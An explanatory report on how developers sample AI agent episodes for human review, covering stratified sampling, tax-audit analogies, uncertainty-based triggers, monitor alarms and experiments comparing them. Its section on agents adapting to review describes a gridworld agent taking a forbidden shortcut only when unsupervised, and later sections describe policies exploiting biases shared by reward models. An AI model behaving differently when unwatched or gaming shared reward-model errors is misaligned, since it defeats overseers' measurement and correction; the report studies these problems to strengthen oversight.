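Random review also gives the labeled episodes roughly the same mix of behavior as the agent's episodes overall. If 30% of episodes involve editing code, about 30% of the labeled ones will too, so the reward model trains most on the behavior it will most often score. This holds only for the policy that produced the episodes, so the developer needs to draw new samples as training changes the policy.

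### Sampling each group separately

In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the episodes into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The developer has to sort by something known about every episode before review, such as the type of task or the length of the transcript. In the running example, 900 episodes are routine and 100 are unusual. A simple random sample of 100 could easily contain as few as five unusual episodes or as many as 15, while a stratified sample contains exactly the number the developer chose. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of all episodes and adds up the results.

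The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing reviews among groups so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Each group gets reviews in proportion to its size times its spread:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of reviews, $n_h$ the number for group $h$, $N_h$ the number of episodes in that group, and $S_h$ the standard deviation of the results within it. For pass-or-fail judgments with failure rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the episodes fail and zero when they all have the same result, so a group with uniform results needs few reviews even if it is large.

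In the example, 5% of routine episodes fail, for a spread of 0.22, and 40% of unusual ones fail, for a spread of 0.49. Multiplying each group's size by its spread gives 196 for the routine group and 49 for the unusual group, so Neyman's rule assigns 80 reviews to routine episodes and 20 to unusual ones.

| Way of choosing 100 episodes | Routine | Unusual | Margin of error (points) | Failures found, on average |
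|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 90 | about 10 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 90 | 10 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Stratified, Neyman's rule | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 5.4 | 22.5 |

Neyman's rule makes 100 reviews as precise as a simple random sample of about 127, a useful but modest gain. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of course notes, recommends sampling equal numbers from each group when the aim is to compare groups, and warns that the overall estimate will be less precise. Here the loss of precision is tiny, and the reviewers find nearly three times as many failures as in a simple random sample. A team that needs failures to train a reward model might well prefer equal numbers. It should not report the raw 22.5% as the agent's failure rate, because equal numbers overrepresent the groups that fail more often.

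Some reviews may also cost more than others because they take longer. According to GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistics office, the best number for each group when costs differ is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per unit. If unusual episodes take four times as long to judge, their weight halves, and they get one review in nine instead of one in five.

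Neyman's rule depends on each group's spread, which nobody knows before reviewing. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on auditing the outputs of AI systems, estimates the spreads from a pilot of ten reviews per group. If all ten outputs were correct, the estimated spread would be zero and the group might get no more reviews. The method therefore adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot, which raises the estimate in this case from 0 to 0.21. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps updating its estimates as labels arrive. It repeatedly draws a plausible set of spreads, given the labels so far, and samples from the group where another label would help most if those spreads were correct. A group with an uncertain spread therefore continues to get some reviews.

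An automatic score can replace the pilot, at some risk. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) calculates each group's spread from a program's predicted chance that people will approve of an output. For one of the systems it tested, people approved of only 77% of the outputs in the highest-scoring group, a spread of 0.42. The rule treated approval in this group as almost certain and gave the group too few labels. A predicted approval rate of 98% would imply a spread of only 0.14.

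A bad score wastes reviews in this design but doesn't bias the result, because the score only sets how many episodes come from each group, and the episodes within each group are drawn at random. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) relies on this separation. A small model answers every test question ten times. The method then groups the questions by how uncertain those answers are and draws at random within each group.

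The savings in human reviews are likely to be moderate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups of outputs, one where an AI judge accounts for 80% of the variation in human ratings and one where it accounts for 10%. Shifting human reviews toward the second group saved at most 12.9% of them. Stratifying by task type is probably worthwhile for most teams because it takes almost no extra work, but it won't make up for a review budget that is ten times too small.

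### Why rare failures escape

Suppose reviewers judge 300 random episodes and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only rates above about 1%. After $n$ reviews with no failures, this limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such reviews.

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has about a 10% chance ($1-0.9999^{1000}$) of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. Reviewers would have to judge about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per episode. An agent that completes a million episodes a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily.

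The 1,000 reviews used to train the reward model most likely include no example of the failure. Even a much larger sample could miss it. If the agent produces ten such failures in 100,000 episodes, the random 10% sample that Amodei and colleagues suggested for a first experiment would contain one on average, but would have about a 35% chance of containing none. A single example among 10,000 labels may also not teach a reward model much.

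Grouping helps reviewers find failures to learn from if the developer can guess where they are, but it does little to show that the other episodes are safe. If an agent destroys a user's data in 100 of a million episodes, and 90 of those cases are among the 10,000 episodes in which it runs a delete command, reviewing 500 episodes from that group would turn up four or five cases on average. Reviewing 500 drawn from all episodes would most likely turn up none. The other ten cases are among the remaining 990,000 episodes. If reviewers check 500 of those and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate there is 0.6%, which allows almost 6,000 cases.

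Pass-or-fail marks also don't record how serious a failure is. Neyman's rule works for any number a reviewer can assign, including an estimate of the damage. If one in 10,000 of a group's episodes does 1,000 units of damage and the others do none, the group's spread is about 10. In a group where each failure does one unit of damage, the spread can't exceed 0.5. The group with rare disasters would therefore get far more reviews for its size. A pilot of ten episodes would almost certainly miss the disasters, so the developer would have to set that group's spread by judgment.

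### Random and targeted tax audits

The best-studied parallel is tax auditing, where authorities have long had to choose between measuring a problem and catching it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Research audits examine a stratified random sample of returns almost line by line, and the IRS uses them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Operational audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. The operational audits depend on the research audits, which also supply the training data for a risk score that helps select which returns to target.

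Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct results were already known. Each year a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 facts about each return, and received the results a year late. It then estimated the average extra tax due across all returns. They repeated this on 20 random subsets of the data.

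A purely greedy method audits the returns with the highest predicted extra tax and uses the same prediction model to estimate the average. A mixed method replaces some of those picks with random ones. The team's own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, picks a group at random, favoring the riskier ones, and then picks a random return from it. Because each return's chance of selection is known, weighting can remove the bias from the estimate.

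| Method | Extra tax found | Audits finding under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Greedy with some random picks | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favoring revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favoring precision | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

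Purely random audits found less than a third as much money as greedy audits, and more than half of the random audits were of taxpayers who owed little or nothing extra. Greedy audits brought in the most money, but their estimate was off by 16.4%. Adaptive bin sampling brought in only about 5% less than greedy audits and almost eliminated the bias.

However, its estimates varied widely. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 31% for the version that favors revenue, 19% for the greedy method, 15% for random audits and 10% for the greedy method with some random picks. This last method has the lowest error despite its bias, but Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for many public purposes. Unbiased estimates also have a practical advantage, because scatter shrinks as an agency pools more years, while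 a bias can persist, and its size is hard to learn without a random sample to compare against.

A review process can reduce bias substantially by choosing a modest share of episodes at random. In the experiment, making about a tenth of the picks random cut the greedy method's bias by more than half. This result applies to agents only by analogy, because an agent's later episodes depend on what people reviewed, while the 2008 tax returns in the experiment stayed the same whichever ones the algorithm selected. Henderson and colleagues also warn that greedy selection may explore less well in a larger population than it did in theirs.

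The IRS has since moved to its own mixture of random and targeted returns. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how the research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021. The new design draws 1,500 of these at random from the whole population, grouped by how likely each return is to reveal kinds of error that are new or have not been seen recently. The other 2,500 are returns with a high expected tax change. The smaller sample already makes estimates for particular groups less precise. It used to include more than 2,500 claims for one tax credit for low-income workers and now includes fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

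For 2019, the IRS drew 4,000 returns by the old method and 4,000 by the new one. This is a sensible way to change a selection rule because it allows a direct comparison. But GAO points out that the agency dropped the old method before the results were in.

Even a perfect random sample doesn't correct for what reviewers overlook. The IRS estimates what its examiners missed by comparing their results statistically, and this adjustment raises its figure for underreported individual tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Officials told GAO that they can't check the adjustment in the field because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. A developer, however, can give the same transcript to several reviewers.

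### When the agent can adapt to review

Taxpayers and drivers change their behavior if they know where inspectors will look. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when an authority should keep that secret. Suppose there are $Z$ miles of road and $G$ police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains $V$ from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of $K$ if caught. If the officers' positions are secret and random, the expected fine per mile is $KG/Z$, and drivers never speed if this exceeds $V$ but always speed if it is less. If the positions are announced and $K$ exceeds $V$, drivers slow down only on the $G$ miles being watched.

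Suppose drivers on a 100-mile road gain $5 for each mile they speed, and the fine is $100. Ten officers in secret positions create an expected fine of $10 per mile, which stops all speeding, while announcing their positions would leave drivers free to speed on 90 miles. With three officers in secret positions, the expected fine is only $3 per mile and nobody slows down, so announcing their positions is better because it protects three miles. It is much better still to announce only that all three are somewhere on a particular 59-mile stretch. The expected fine there is just over $5 per mile, so drivers obey the limit on all 59 miles. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar on a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced a crackdown on drunk driving along 250 miles of one interstate.

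He applied the same reasoning to school exams, where announcing the questions motivates students who would otherwise study nothing, but narrows what the others learn. There is evidence that predictability has such effects. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) examined three US states' mathematics and reading tests and found that they regularly emphasized some parts of the curriculum and left out others. Students did better on the parts that had made up more of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them.

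Unlike Lazear's driver, an agent in training doesn't need an announcement to learn a predictable pattern of review, because it can learn the pattern from the rewards alone. But a reward model can also extend a penalty from reviewed episodes to similar unreviewed ones, whereas police can't fine drivers on a road they aren't watching. If the reward model generalizes well, a low review rate may therefore deter more than the formula implies.

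*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of what happens without such generalization. An agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden square, where the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, which is true in a random half of the episodes. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way every time. They trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

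The inspections were random, but the agent could tell which episodes were inspected. If it couldn't, the shortcut would have carried an average penalty of 15 points, and the long way would have been better as long as it took fewer than 15 extra steps. This is Lazear's condition again, with the steps avoided as the gain from cheating. In general, an agent that can tell reviewed episodes from unreviewed ones can learn different behavior for each, and the failure rate in the reviewed episodes is then a poor estimate of the rate in the others.

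Leike and colleagues suggest randomized inspections as one remedy, so that the agent always has a reason to act as if the supervisor were there. They also suggest penalizing the agent in training whenever its actions depend on whether the supervisor is present. For transcripts, the simplest precaution is to draw the sample only after the episodes have ended, from a log that records every episode in the same way. The agent then can't know during an episode whether anyone will review it.

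## Letting novelty or model uncertainty trigger review

Triggered review can find more failures per hour than random review, but its scores measure model uncertainty, novelty or similarity to known problems, not failure itself. A trigger therefore biases the labels wherever its scores don't match the real failures.

### Disagreement among reward models

The best-known trigger, disagreement among reward models, comes from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues. They trained three reward models, each on its own random sample, drawn with replacement, of the comparisons people had made so far. To choose the next questions, a program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see. Each model predicted which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and the program sent people the tenth of the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

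Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the variance for simple votes. If a share $p$ of the predictors favors clip A, it is

$$p(1-p)$$

The variance of the votes is zero when all predictors agree and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when they split evenly. Three predictors can produce only two values: 0 for a unanimous vote and about 0.22 for a vote of two to one. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) instead uses the variance of the predicted probabilities, which also reflects how far apart the predictions are. If three predictors put the probability that a person will prefer A at 95%, 95% and 5%, the variance is 0.18. If they put it at 55%, 55% and 45%, the variance is 0.002, although the vote is two to one in both cases.

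This method assumes that predictors trained on different samples will agree where labels are plentiful and diverge where they are scarce. Christiano and colleagues call their version "a crude approximation", and on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. One weakness is that votes also split when the reviewers are divided. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, three well-trained predictors might put the chance that a reviewer prefers the longer answer at 49%, 50% and 52%. Their votes would be split, but collecting more labels would not resolve the disagreement.

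### Information gain and entropy

Christiano and colleagues thought that a program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer. Expected information gain, which Shin and colleagues also tested, is one way to approximate this. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that, for a question with two possible answers, is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. If predictor $m$ of $M$ gives clip A a chance $p_m$ of being preferred, and $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, the gain is about

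$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

The gain is high when each predictor is confident but they contradict each other. For predictions of 95%, 95% and 5%, the gain is $0.93-0.29$, or about 0.65 bits. If all three predictions are 50%, the gain is $1-1=0$, so the program doesn't ask about a case that all three rate as even odds. In Shin and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, however, choosing questions by plain disagreement within an ensemble did better than the alternatives.

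The formula also shows that the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between predictors. A trigger based on information gain uses only the disagreement term, while one based on total entropy uses both.

Whether ranking by disagreement or by total entropy works better depends on where the errors come from. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 classifiers and a team that could review 10% of the cases. Ranking by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than ranking by total entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The classifiers shared the same ambiguous inputs, so they tended to be unsure about the same cases.

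*Wrong Together* (2026), which used language models to simulate users, found the opposite. Disagreement between models predicted errors much better than entropy did, with an AUC 0.23 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is likely because people give varied answers to some questions, so high entropy on those questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model is wrong. A team can check which score suits its own agent by testing how well each ranks a random sample of episodes that people have already judged.

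Entropy can also come from the policy itself, without any reward model. In the method that Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested on language models, the policy $\pi$ writes $M$ responses to each prompt $x$, and a program estimates the entropy as

$$H\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y^{(m)}\mid x)$$

where $y^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th response. The score is high if the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. Because log-probabilities add up over the words of a response, it also favors long responses unless the program corrects for length. A request for a poem will score higher than a question about a date, although the poem can hardly be wrong. A false date that the policy gives with confidence every time scores close to zero.

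After choosing the prompts with the highest entropy, the method picks the pairs of responses whose estimated rewards are furthest apart. Compared with random choice, it barely increased how often judges preferred the trained model. *CoAct* (2026) describes a trigger that instead picks the pairs whose order the model is least certain of.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give an argument for choosing the uncertain pairs. A model may have only a rough estimate of how much better one response is, but if the whole range of plausible values is above zero, the better response is already clear. The model learns more from a pair whose range is narrower but includes zero. However, their analysis assumes that no pair is exactly tied, and close pairs require many answers. If 51% of people prefer response A, establishing that a majority prefers it takes about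 9,600 answers from that pair alone, compared with about 20 if 70% prefer it. A model that also learns from similar pairs needs fewer.

### Distance from past episodes and monitor alarms

A novelty trigger turns each episode into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar episodes get similar lists. It measures how far each episode is from the nearest one that people have reviewed and sends the farthest ones to reviewers. Which episodes it selects depends on what the numbers represent. A transcript in which the agent deletes the wrong file may differ from a successful one by a single word and so look familiar. Episodes with garbled text or rare languages look novel whether or not the agent did its job.

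The fifth kind of trigger is an alarm from a monitor, a separate program, often a language model, that reads each transcript and scores it for signs of trouble. Developers can aim the monitor at a particular failure, such as lying about having run a test, which makes it more direct than the other triggers. But the monitor also flags harmless episodes that resemble the failure, and it is worst at catching failures nobody thought to describe.

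| Trigger | What raises the score | Over-samples | Under-samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Reward models make different predictions | Ambiguous clips, thinly labeled behavior | Errors the models share |
| Information gain | Confident predictions contradict each other | Unusual cases on which models extrapolate differently | Errors the models share |
| Output entropy | The policy could respond in many ways | Open-ended requests, long responses | Confident, repeated mistakes |
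| Distance | Nothing similar has had a review | Garbled or rare episodes | Failures that look like ordinary successes |
| Monitor alarm | The transcript resembles a known problem | Expected failures and harmless lookalikes | Failures nobody anticipated |

### Errors that every predictor shares

Suppose an agent writes two answers to a question, one short and correct, the other long and wrong, and people would prefer the correct one. If one of three predictors gives too much weight to length, the vote is two to one and the variance is 0.22. The pair then has a good chance of reaching a person, whose choice corrects the predictor. If all three give too much weight to length, they all favor the wrong answer. The variance is $1\times 0=0$, so the pair goes to the bottom of the ranking, and people won't see it as long as the predictors disagree on enough other pairs. The policy keeps getting rewarded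 for long wrong answers and produces more of them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that this blind spot is a matter of arithmetic. They split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u$ of its own, independent of the others. With $J$ judges, the variance of the error in their average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

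while their expected disagreement is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The second formula doesn't include the shared error. If three judges have independent errors, each with variance 0.9, their disagreement is 0.6 and the error variance of their average is 0.3. If they share the same error, also with variance 0.9, their disagreement is zero, which makes the panel look more reliable, but the error variance of their average is 0.9, three times as large.

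Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without outside information or further assumptions, no analysis of the judges' scores can determine whether the judges are biased toward long answers or long answers really are better, because the scores would be the same in both cases.

Such errors have appeared in experiments that trained language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) trained policies against ensembles of reward models and found five faults that every member rewarded. In one case, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%, although people had shown no preference for lists. In another, summaries doubled in length. Training had led the policy to produce outputs on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The ensembles supplied the reward and did not choose episodes for review, but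 a trigger based on their disagreement would have had little disagreement to detect.

Adding more predictors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training converges on the policy that the biased average favors. More varied predictors help somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models that were pretrained separately than from ones that differed only in fine-tuning. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better predictors may also share more of their errors.

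Even when most models make the same error, though, at least one usually disagrees, so a trigger based on disagreement can catch errors that a majority vote misses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So at least one model was right on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong, and a trigger that reacted to any dissent would have flagged those questions. It would also have flagged many that the majority got right.

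To find the errors that remain, a team needs judgments from outside the ensemble. Another type of automatic judge may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of judge. People can supply the outside judgment if they see some episodes on which the predictors agree. But reviewers also make mistakes, and a reviewer's mistake looks the same as an error shared by all the predictors. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the predictors with two outside standards whose errors are independent. Ideally the standards are of different kinds, such as a judge outside the ensemble and a program that checks the answer exactly.

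### Episodes that no label can settle

Triggers can also keep selecting episodes from which the model learns nothing. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on models that answer questions about pictures, and none consistently improved on choosing questions at random. To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions in such datasets, confidence started low and stayed low.

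Few of these questions were labeling errors. Karamcheti and colleagues examined 100 hard questions from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognizable group, which they call a collective outlier. In one dataset, the questions required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. In the other, they were either too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things, or required several steps of reasoning.

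All the main triggers favored these questions, for different reasons. The models were unsure of them, so entropy was high. Predictions varied between runs of the model, so disagreement was also high. Distance-based selection picked them because they differed from the labeled examples. The model never learned to represent them properly, so they kept looking new and the method kept picking them. When the team removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, the triggers needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice.

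Those models were far weaker than current ones, which can read text in pictures. But vague requests still have no single right answer, and an agent's log may contain many tasks that the agent cannot yet do. Reviewing these helps measure failures but may add little to training.

Bad labels can also spoil a score-based method in language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used one model's predictions to choose which questions to test another on. This typically cut the error in the performance estimate by 25% to 50%. One combination of models did poorly on a set of sentences labeled by sentiment, and the team traced the failure to many incorrect labels.

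Uncertain episodes may also be the ones that people label worst. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared labeling errors concentrated on hard examples with errors scattered at random. On one of three small tabular datasets, the concentrated errors damaged uncertainty-based selection more than the random ones did at six of eight error rates, but on the other two datasets they never did. A team can look for this problem by having two people independently judge some of the triggered episodes.

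### Why flagged episodes can't reveal what the flag missed

Medical screening tests have the same problem. A patient with an abnormal scan usually gets a biopsy, which settles whether they have the disease, while a patient with a normal scan usually doesn't. Researchers who judge the scan only by the patients with biopsies overestimate the share of cases it detects. This is called partial verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

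*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan had detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

The correction extends the results in each group to the whole group. If $n_1$ patients have abnormal scans and $n_2$ have normal ones, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of biopsies in each group that find disease, the share of disease that the scan catches is

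$$\frac{n_1 f_1}{n_1 f_1+n_2 f_2}$$

Here $n_1f_1$ is about 67 and $n_2f_2$ is 50, so the scan catches only 57% of cases. If nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy, $f_2$ would be unknown and we couldn't calculate this percentage.

Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts for review, and reviewers confirm that 120 of them are failures. The developers can conclude that 60% of the flagged transcripts are failures, but they don't know how many of the other 9,800 are. The monitor could have caught most of the failures or only a small fraction of them.

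| Failure rate among unflagged transcripts | Failures missed | Share of all failures the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 98 | 55% |
| 5% | 490 | 20% |

Only reviewing unflagged transcripts can narrow this range, and reviewing a few is not enough. In the medical example, finding two diseased patients with normal scans instead of five would raise the corrected figure from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%.

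The correction also assumes that only the test result affected who got checked. If reviewers open unflagged transcripts mainly because a customer complained, those transcripts will contain more failures than other unflagged ones, and the monitor will look worse than it is.

### Designing a trigger

A team can use a threshold or a ranking to turn trigger scores into a list of episodes to review. With a threshold, people review every episode above a fixed score. The standard stays the same, but the workload varies, and a faulty update to the agent could multiply the alarms overnight. With a ranking, such as the one Christiano and colleagues used, people review a fixed number of the highest-scoring episodes, such as the top 100 each day. The workload is steady, but on a bad day the 101st episode may be worse than anything people saw the day before. A reasonable combination is a threshold for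 alarms too serious to skip and a ranking for everything else.

Either way, the highest scores may all come from one bug or one group of unanswerable requests. A cap on each type of episode, such as ten a day, limits how much review time any one type can take up. As with a cap on prompts per user, the program should draw the ten at random and record how many episodes qualified. If reviewers often answer "cannot tell" for one type, its cap should probably be lowered.

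Finally, some reviews should go to episodes drawn at random from those the trigger did not select. In the running example of 1,000 episodes, reviewers who received all 100 unusual episodes found 40 failures but none of the 45 in routine work. If the trigger instead selects 80 of the unusual episodes and the other 20 reviews go to a random draw from the remaining 920 episodes, reviewers find about 33 failures, but every episode the trigger did not select has a 2.2% chance of review. The draw has about a 64% chance of including at least one routine failure, and if the pattern repeats daily, a week of draws will almost certainly include one.

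Berrada and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff by drawing examples with probability proportional to their scores. An episode with half the top score is then half as likely to be drawn at each step as the top-scoring episode. When disagreement is the score, this method still misses the shared errors, because zero variance gives zero probability. Adding a small constant to every score before the draw gives those episodes a chance of being selected.

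## Experiments comparing triggered review with random review

A trigger is worth using only if an agent learns more from the labels chosen by the trigger than from the same number of random ones. Researchers can test this by training the same agent twice with the same number of labels, changing only the selection rule. In such experiments, which go back to at least 2017, triggers have produced clear gains on some tasks, mostly where the agent still had a lot to learn. Random selection did as well or better on many others.

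### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues normally sent reviewers the pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed most. To see which parts of their system mattered, they removed one at a time. One version chose pairs at random but kept all three reward models, so only the selection rule changed. Agents learned simulated robotics tasks from 700 labels and Atari games from 5,500, with results averaged over five and three runs, respectively. A program supplied the labels by comparing the clips' true rewards, so no label was wrong. On some tasks, agents trained with the trigger did worse than those trained on random pairs, even though error-free labels should have favored the trigger, since people make most of their mistakes on close calls.

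A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each. They drew clips at random. They would have preferred to select clips by uncertainty, but selecting by disagreement among reward models worked no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. They report this in a single sentence, without supporting data.

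Their main results show that no selection rule can choose an episode the agent never produces. Some of their agents also learned from recordings of expert players. Without the recordings, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that are hard to explore, and extra labels did not help them in Hero. In Q\*bert, agents with recordings did better with about 1,100 labels than agents without them did with 6,800.

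The B-Pref benchmark (Lee and colleagues, 2021), which uses artificial teachers, also gave triggers little support. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) cites it as finding that random selection was competitive with triggers in many environments.

Triggered review outperformed random review in one of the few experiments to use labels from people. Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of clips for each selection rule. The random rule chose all its pairs at random. The disagreement rule started with 20 random pairs, trained several reward models on them, and added the 40 pairs on which the models disagreed most, then repeated the training and selection. A third rule chose pairs by the entropy of the predicted preference. The agents then learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes, using the reward model's predictions as their reward.

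The table shows average scores over three runs, with standard deviations. A score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot hopping | 42.8 ± 5.3 | 63.3 ± 8.6 | 44.5 ± 6.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 47.0 ± 11.9 | 64.4 ± 6.6 | 62.7 ± 7.5 |

On the hopping task, disagreement raised the score by about 20 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Entropy gained less than two.

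The maze result is doubtful. The random rule's score and standard deviation match, to two decimal places, a result that Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for a different learning algorithm, while the entropy rule's figures match their main result for the algorithm used here. If someone copied the wrong entry and random selection scored 62.7, the trigger's advantage would shrink to less than two points.

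### Preference training of language models

Oh and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. They used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and the update makes that response more likely relative to the other. The policy's own probabilities then imply a reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

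$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this training, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A response has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The trigger chose high-entropy prompts and then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implied reward. The control drew pairs at random and received the same number of labels.

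The experiment covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of training data: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Automatic judges supplied all the labels. They included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues trained each combination three times and measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether the model kept its general abilities.

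Random selection had a higher average win rate than the trigger in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The trigger had the higher rate in the other 10. The table shows some of these combinations, including the extremes, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Data, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, trigger | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, trigger |
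|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 | -0.58 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | -9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | -12.35 | -0.39 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | -9.42 |
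| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | -9.63 | -9.40 |

The trigger's best result was with Gemma-2B, one of the smallest models, on harmlessness data. With the Beaver judge, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection and did not fall under the trigger. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points, about what three runs would produce if one lost 28 points and the other two lost almost none. Random selection therefore probably caused occasional large losses rather than a small loss in every run.

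Oh and colleagues suggest that the trigger may make training more stable for fragile models, but their other results support this only weakly. On instruction data with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under the trigger but not under random selection. With the Skywork judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both rules. Across all 27 combinations, average losses of that size occurred six times under random selection and three times under the trigger. With only three runs per combination, this difference could easily be due to chance.

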